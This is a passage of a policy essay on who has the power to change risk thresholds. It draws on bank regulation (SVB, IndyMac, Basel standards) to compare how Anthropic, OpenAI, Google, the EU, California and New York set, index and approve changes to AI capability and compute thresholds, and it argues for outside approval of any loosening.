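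Both reviews had an author or sponsor with a stake in the findings. Barr was judging his own agency and partly blamed policies from before his time. The American Prospect (2026) reports that several senators reminded Bowman she had voted for the tailoring rule. In October, *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* (Appel, 2026) again blamed the Fed board's own decisions.

Both findings can be true, because the tailoring rule could have left SVB with too few liquid assets going into the crisis even if it did not slow supervisors down. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* summarizes the new review as finding that deregulation did not contribute to the collapse, but a finding about delay is too narrow to support that conclusion.

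Neither review supports the assumption behind the higher threshold, that a bank of this size could fail without endangering the system. Two days after SVB closed, the government declared an exception for systemic risk and guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature Bank, a smaller New York bank that had just failed. Barr wrote that SVB's failure had consequences the tailoring framework did not account for. The old threshold was also a crude proxy, since it measured size and SVB's danger came from its bonds and depositors, but it would have put SVB under stricter rules.

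### Indexing to inflation

Part of the case for raising old bank thresholds is that money loses value. Indexing deals with this by adjusting a threshold automatically. Had Congress indexed the $50 billion figure from 2010, it would have ended up far below $250 billion:

| Adjusted for | In 2018 | In 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | $58 billion | $67 billion |
| Size of the US economy | $69 billion | $86 billion |
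| Level Congress chose | $250 billion | $250 billion |

SVB would have been well above either indexed figure when it failed. Inflation explains only $8 billion of the $200 billion increase in the threshold in 2018, and the rest reflected a judgment about risk.

US regulators have recently begun to index other thresholds. In November 2025, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) tied many of its dollar thresholds to consumer prices, normally with an adjustment every two years rather than every five, as the Fed plans. The FDIC also made some large initial increases, such as raising the size at which banks need a formal assessment of their financial controls from $1 billion to $5 billion, although prices had risen only about 65% since regulators set the old figure in 2005. Reviewers should judge such an initial increase separately, because the indexing rule does not justify it.

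A price index would also suit the dollar figures in AI rules, such as the revenue threshold in SB 53.

Compute thresholds are harder, and even the direction of the adjustment depends on their purpose. A threshold has to fall to keep marking a fixed level of danger, but rise to keep picking out only the few largest models. The rate is a problem too. If a bank index is wrong by one percentage point a year, the threshold is off by about 5% after five years. If lawmakers lower a compute threshold threefold a year and the true rate is tenfold, after three years the threshold is too high by a factor of

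(10 ÷ 3)³ ≈ 37

A regulator could avoid forecasting the rate by choosing a reference model and checking each year for the least compute anyone had used to match it. If the reference model took 10^25 operations and somebody matched it with 3 × 10^24, the threshold would move to the lower figure. The regulator would have to exclude distilled models and cover them separately, because a single distilled model trained with little compute could lower the threshold so far that it covered hundreds of weak models. The threshold would also lag, because it would fall only after a more efficient model had matched the reference, and the first such model would not be covered. But the changes would follow evidence and would not need a vote each time.

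Thresholds written in words have no number to index. Developers can only review them and decide whether to keep them.

### The burden of proof

Whoever wants to retire a threshold usually gains from its removal and often has the best evidence about it. That is a reason to make them prove their case. How much proof they need depends on what is at stake. Suppose a safeguard costs C a year, the harm would cost L, and the safeguard would prevent a share e of such harms. Keeping it is worth the money unless the yearly chance of the harm, p, is below

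p = C ÷ (e × L)

If a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would prevent half of all $10 billion disasters of a certain kind, retiring it is justified only if the chance of such a disaster is below 0.4% a year. A developer that shows the chance is low, say 5%, is still far from that limit. The limit is even lower for a duty that costs little, such as reporting, although a report by itself prevents fewer disasters.

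Karnofsky opposes any strong presumption against change. He thinks people should judge each revision on its merits and resist it only if it would weaken a good policy without a good reason. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy had he known how people would treat later revisions. Such a presumption has a real drawback, because developers will be slow to adopt useful thresholds if they can never drop the ones that turn out to be bad.

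A developer could reduce that problem by marking a threshold as a placeholder when adopting it and setting a date to decide whether to keep it. Before that date, anyone who wanted to remove the threshold would have to justify removing it. On the date, the developer would have to publish a theory of harm that justified keeping the threshold or explain why it had found none. This approach would have suited Anthropic's replication threshold. A threshold that rests on a developed theory of harm, as OpenAI's cyber thresholds do, should stay until somebody refutes the theory.

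The burden should also continue after a threshold is retired. The developer or legislature could publish the assumption it relied on and name the event that would prove it wrong. For the 2018 bank law, that event would have been a rescue of depositors at a bank with less than $250 billion in assets to protect the wider system. Such a rescue happened within five years. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023) reported that the Fed said it would revisit its rules for banks above $100 billion, but the $250 billion threshold is still in force.

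## Who has the authority to change a threshold

Only Congress can change the $250 billion threshold for banks, so banks that want it changed have to persuade legislators. AI developers can usually change their capability thresholds themselves.

How freely a threshold can be changed depends on who proposes changes, who approves them, who, if anyone, can veto them, and who decides whether a particular model has reached the threshold. A veto lets its holder block a change but not write a different one.

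Deciding whether a company meets a threshold can matter as much as rewriting the threshold. In 2008, the mortgage lender IndyMac needed a capital ratio of 10% to count as "well capitalized", and at the end of March it fell just short. In May, a regional director at its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, let it count $18 million that its parent company had just paid in as if the money had arrived by March 31. IndyMac then met the threshold, which was still 10%. The bank failed in July, which cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion.

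A developer that judges a borderline model to be below a threshold avoids the same requirements as if it had raised the threshold. Because this judgment doesn't change the framework, outsiders have no new version to compare with the old one.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The three companies' main frameworks divide the powers as follows:

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
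| Propose a change | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Not named; the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals and makes a recommendation | Not named |
| Approve it | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Not named; "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version |
| Veto it | Nobody outside the board | The board can reverse the decision | Not specified |
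| Decide whether a model has reached a threshold | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer, who approve the risk report | Safety Advisory Group assesses; chief executive or designee has the final say | Not named |

No outsider can approve or veto a change at any of the three. Anthropic comes closest, because the trustees hold no shares in the company. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the trustees had appointed Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis. But the board only has to consult the Trust about a new threshold and can ignore its advice.

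The Trust has more influence through the board itself, since it elects four of the seven directors. However, one of those four seats was vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If the Trust's three directors had opposed a looser threshold and the other three had supported it, the chief executive would have broken the tie. The chief executive also proposes the changes, and so could have both proposed a change and cast the deciding vote for it. Filling the seat would give the Trust's directors a majority.

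That majority may not last. The agreement governing the Trust is not public, but loops presumes that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve it. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects this to put increasing pressure on the arrangement.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less independence. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The OpenAI framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, but it first has to learn that the decision was bad and choose to step in, perhaps after a model is already on sale.

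The leadership also decides how much staff and money the work gets. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Such a reorganization could weaken the people best placed to object to a new threshold, but nothing in the framework would require the board to approve it.

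A different process applies to the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal compliance document that OpenAI (2026) published in May. Seven officials or groups can propose changes, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the document needs. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which leaves it unclear whether either could block them.

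OpenAI defines the Critical level for cyberattacks in almost the same words in its Preparedness Framework and its legal document. It could loosen either definition without changing the other, so an outsider would have to watch both.

Google's framework makes it hardest to hold anyone accountable for changing a threshold. It mentions escalation procedures and clearly defined responsibilities but doesn't identify who holds those responsibilities. If Google raised a critical capability level, a reader could not tell whether the right body had approved the change.

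Outsiders have recently gained more access to AI companies, but no vote on thresholds. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could check only that the board had voted on a new threshold, not whether the threshold was any good.

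### Changes that no board has to approve

A company can also change how a threshold works without changing its wording. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". When the company noticed that its automated-research threshold could be read in two ways, the officer could arguably have chosen one alone. The company instead clarified the threshold in a new version of the policy, which the board had to approve.

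Companies can also change the test scores that trigger a warning. Anthropic lowered its warning level in the virus-protocol test from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8 without amending its policy. Google's staff can move an alert threshold if a model that reaches it turns out to be far from the critical level. When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides.

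A board can't vote on every test score, and it would probably make worse choices than the people who designed the test. But it could limit when staff change the cut-offs. Staff could change a cut-off freely before testing a new model, but would need the board's approval once they had seen any results. The board would then review the most suspicious changes and leave the routine ones to the experts.

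### What governments can change

The European Union has the most developed procedure. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with technological advances, such as more efficient algorithms and hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote on the whole. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.

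The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. This is much faster than passing ordinary legislation. The Commission appears not to have used this power so far. The threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations, although the compute needed for a given capability has fallen a long way since legislators agreed on that figure.

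The Commission can also designate an individual model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is an exception, and the Commission decides. These powers make an outdated threshold less harmful, because the Commission can correct the status of individual models that the threshold misclassifies. However, it can only designate a model below the threshold if officials notice it.

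California's legislature wrote the 10^26 threshold into SB 53, so only another law can change it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether and how to update the law's definitions, starting by January 1, 2027. The department has to consider, among other things, whether developers could tell in advance that a definition covers them and whether outsiders could verify it. Those criteria favor compute over capability tests, even if compute has become a poorer guide to danger.

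New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on the same day, has the same compute threshold and a similar procedure for changing it through the legislature. It also creates an office that can issue regulations under the act. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, the bank supervisor that closed Signature Bank in 2023. Its regulations can add detail to the act but can't change the compute threshold, because legislators wrote that number into the statute.

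| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Who proposes a change | Commission | Legislators, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Legislators |
| Who approves it | Commission | Legislature | Legislature |
| Who can veto it | Parliament or Council | Governor, unless two thirds of both houses override | Governor, unless two thirds of both houses override |
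| Who decides whether a model is covered | Developer notifies; Commission can designate or exempt | Developer, subject to enforcement by the attorney general | Developer, subject to enforcement by the state |

These arrangements apply only to the compute thresholds, and developers in all three places write most of their own capability thresholds. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but the developer can avoid future violations by changing the framework first. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice have to send an updated framework to the Commission within five business days. Neither California nor the Commission has to approve the change.

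Developers' choices also influence the law. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act. If a company redefines a threshold today, legislators may later copy the new version.

Congress has not replaced the reporting threshold that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations for Department of Energy testing before deploying them. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for a federal standard that would override many of them. Such a standard could take away California's and New York's power to change their thresholds.

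Some of the current federal proposals, including Amodei's, come from developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls for common rules that governments strengthen "as capabilities evolve" and for stronger public institutions to test models before release. Testing by these institutions would give the government a say in whether a model had reached a threshold, even if the developer still defined the threshold.

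### How banking divides the powers

In banking, no single body holds all four powers. The Basel Committee proposes standards, which its 45 members, from 28 countries and other jurisdictions, agree on by consensus. A group of central bank governors and heads of supervision endorses the major ones. The standards don't bind banks until national or EU authorities adopt them. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies publish a draft, take comments and then vote on a final rule, which a court can strike down if they skip a step. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council pass most of the rules as legislation.

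This process is slow, as the output floor showed, and a country can decline to adopt rules its own representatives agreed to. But a bank that wants a lower risk weight has to persuade several bodies that don't share its profits.

Banks calculate their own capital ratios, and those with approved internal models supply many of the inputs themselves. Supervisors check the results, decide which models a bank may use, and can withdraw that permission.

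Supervisors can also set a higher requirement for one bank. Take the earlier bank with $150 million of risk-weighted assets and $12 million of capital, which just meets the 8% minimum. If inspectors find that it has lent too much to a single industry, a risk the formula ignores, they might raise its minimum to 10%, or $15 million. The general rule stays the same for other banks, and the supervisor doesn't have to wait for the Basel Committee to improve the formula.

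In the euro area, the ECB sets such requirements after a yearly review of each large bank. A bank that objects can ask a separate review board to reconsider the decision, or take the ECB to court. So although the ECB has wide discretion, it has to give reasons that could survive a challenge.

The rules also let banks be more cautious than supervisors require. Most banks hold some capital above their requirement and can decide for themselves how much. AI law could similarly require a developer to get permission to go below a legal minimum, but let it add or drop stricter thresholds of its own. This would address the worry that developers won't try out useful thresholds if they can never withdraw them.

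### The case for outside approval

The argument that developers should not change their own thresholds alone has five premises:

1. A developer usually gains from loosening a threshold that one of its models is about to reach.
2. Other people would bear most of the harm if the change were a mistake.
3. Outsiders can't see enough of the evidence to punish a bad change.
4. The people who check the decision inside the company share its interests.
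5. An outside approver would stop enough bad changes to make up for the good ones it blocked or delayed.

Companies clearly gain from loosening thresholds, but they don't always do so. OpenAI declared Astra Critical although this brought costs and delays, and Anthropic has tightened its policy several times. A reputation for caution also has commercial value. Still, the choice now affects real products at these companies. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework now that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Under the current procedure, the leadership that released Astra will also approve the next definition of Critical. OpenAI "intend[s] to involve external organizations" as its approach develops, but has not said whether any of them will have a vote.

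The premise about who bears the harm has the most support. In the earlier example, a safeguard that cost $20 million a year and would prevent half of all $10 billion disasters was worth keeping unless the yearly chance of one was below 0.4%. Suppose the developer would lose only a tenth of the $10 billion, because it would go bankrupt or victims couldn't prove their case. Its own break-even point is

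$20 million ÷ (0.5 × $1 billion) = 4%

If the true chance is between 0.4% and 4%, even an honest and careful developer gains by dropping a safeguard that everyone else needs. Full liability would bring the two figures closer together, but no company could pay for the worst harms the frameworks describe.

Publicity can discipline a company if outsiders can judge what it did. METR's reviews and OpenAI's embedded assessors have made that judgment easier, so the third premise is weaker than it was a year ago. But METR couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative about Anthropic's research, and customers who depend on a model may not leave over a change in a definition.

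People also disagree about what a company owes them when it changes a promise. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, while Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Both are right. The problem with a commitment that only its maker can enforce is that the maker can change it after others have relied on it.

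The Trust is the best evidence that a company can create a fairly independent internal check. Its trustees choose their own successors and don't profit from a release. Anthropic's policy already requires the Trust's explicit approval for a risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic could add a sentence extending that requirement to any change that loosens a threshold. The Trust's approval would be a weaker check than a regulator's, since shareholders may be able to dissolve the Trust, but Anthropic could require it without waiting for Congress.

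### Expertise, speed and capture

Most objections concern the last premise, that an outside approver would do more good than harm. One objection is that nobody understands a new model as well as the people who built it. The same is true of banks' risk models, which supervisors still approve. An approver has to judge whether the developer's evidence supports the new threshold, not design a better one, and can refuse the change until the evidence is sufficient. METR did this kind of work when it found that Anthropic's conclusion was probably right but that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

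The approver would need access to unreleased models and would have to hire people who could earn far more at a developer. Without both, it would end up approving any proposal it couldn't refute.

A regulator would have to answer quickly, since 27 days passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release. An answer that took six months would be useless. But delay is mainly harmful when a threshold needs to become stricter, and a developer wouldn't need permission for that. A developer that wants a looser threshold could apply before the model is finished, so waiting up to 30 days for an answer would cause little trouble. The wait would matter more if the developer discovered the need for the change only after seeing the model's scores, but that is also when outsiders have most reason to be suspicious.

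The risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to address. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which helped IndyMac, got its funding from fees paid by the institutions it supervised, and a bank that disliked its supervisor could often switch to another by changing its legal form. Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched to the Office in 2007. Congress abolished the agency after the crisis.

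A body that approves changes to AI thresholds could avoid some of these incentives. Developers shouldn't be able to choose it, and its budget shouldn't depend on any one of them. Anthropic applies part of this idea to the outside reviewers of its risk reports, who are not allowed to have a financial interest in the company. It also excludes organizations whose revenue and success depend entirely on working with companies like Anthropic.

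Governments have their own interests, such as beating other countries, so a government approver might press a developer to loosen a threshold the developer wanted to keep. Giving the approver only a veto would limit this danger, because it could refuse a looser threshold but not demand one.

To illustrate how good an approver has to be, suppose 80% of the looser thresholds that developers propose are sensible and 20% are mistakes. Suppose also that blocking a sensible change does 1 unit of harm, and approving a mistake does either 10 units or 1.

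| Approver | Share of mistakes it stops | Share of sensible changes it blocks | Average loss if a mistake costs 10 | Average loss if a mistake costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Competent | 75% | 20% | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Captured or out of its depth | 10% | 20% | 1.96 | 0.34 |

Suppose 20% of proposed threshold changes are mistakes, and a competent approver misses a quarter of these and blocks 20% of the sensible changes. If a mistake does ten times as much harm as blocking a sensible change, the expected loss per proposal is (0.2 × 0.25 × 10) + (0.8 × 0.2 × 1) = 0.66, compared with 0.2 × 10 = 2 without an approver. The approver therefore cuts the loss by about two thirds. But it does slightly more harm than good when mistakes are minor, which is an argument for leaving minor thresholds to the company.

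Where mistakes do more harm, even the bad approver is slightly better than none. In that case, an approver that blocks a fifth of sensible changes is worth having if it stops more than 8% of the mistakes, and the bad approver stops a tenth. But the table doesn't account for the risk that people may trust a threshold more because a regulator approved it, and stop checking it themselves. This could easily make an approver that stops only a tenth of the mistakes do more harm than good, so such an approver should have to publish its reasons and let outside experts dispute them.

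Anthropic accepts much of the conclusion, since it recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments. It suggests that independent bodies might do this voluntarily until governments act. It also wants countries to harmonize their standards of evidence, because developers could otherwise choose the least demanding approver, as American mortgage lenders did.

### Fixed rules, discretion and one-way changes

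An approver could follow fixed rules, use its own judgment or treat stricter and looser changes differently. In the 1980s, US supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded with a 1991 law that replaced much of the supervisors' judgment with fixed rules. If a bank's tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of its assets, its supervisor normally has 90 days to put it into receivership or take over its management.

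A fixed rule protects supervisors from pressure and from their own optimism, but it fails when the measure it relies on misses the risk. SVB's reported capital ratios were well above the legal minimum at the end of 2022, ten weeks before it failed, so the 1991 law did not require supervisors to act. An AI rule that nobody could adjust would stay in force even after it became outdated.

Supervisors can handle unusual cases better with discretion than with fixed rules. A supervisor with good judgment could have seen the danger in SVB's bonds and depositors, but the Federal Reserve made little use of its discretion over banks of that size. The people who hold discretion also change. The Fed went from proposing higher capital requirements to proposing lower ones within three years, and in that time a new administration took office and the Fed's vice chair for supervision changed. Whoever has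 discretion over AI thresholds could reverse them as quickly.

A one-way rule would let a developer tighten a threshold immediately but require outside approval to loosen it. European rules for changes to banks' credit risk models work roughly like this, because large reductions in risk-weighted assets need the supervisor's permission while increases usually don't. The countercyclical buffer works the other way around. Increases take effect slowly and cuts immediately, since a sudden increase could sharply reduce lending and a quick cut helps banks absorb losses. Which direction should be easier depends on which mistake would do more harm. For a threshold against catastrophic AI misuse, loosening too far is nearly always the worse mistake.

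The rule suits thresholds that a company sets for itself better than thresholds set in law. A developer that tightens its own framework mostly burdens itself, but lowering a compute threshold in a statute burdens every developer whose models it newly covers, including smaller competitors of any companies that lobbied for the change. Governments should therefore consult before they tighten a legal threshold, except in an emergency.

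If thresholds are easy to tighten and hard to loosen, overly strict ones accumulate. A developer that hurriedly adds five thresholds, two of them pointless, may have to keep all five. The approver can reduce this problem by answering quickly and by accepting weaker evidence for loosening thresholds that guard against smaller harms. The EU treats silence as consent for delegated acts, but the approver shouldn't do the same. If it misses its deadline, the old threshold should stay in force, and the developer should be able to appeal to a court or review board.

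The approver, not the developer, should also decide which changes count as loosening. Anthropic described its April 2026 redefinition of the automated-research threshold as mostly a clarification, but on one reading of the old text it was a large loosening. Under a one-way rule, a developer that classified its own changes could put such a change into effect at once by calling it a clarification. The approver would have to classify new interpretations and test cut-offs as well as new wording. Otherwise, a developer that couldn't get a looser threshold approved could keep the threshold the same and change what counts as meeting it, as IndyMac's supervisor did.
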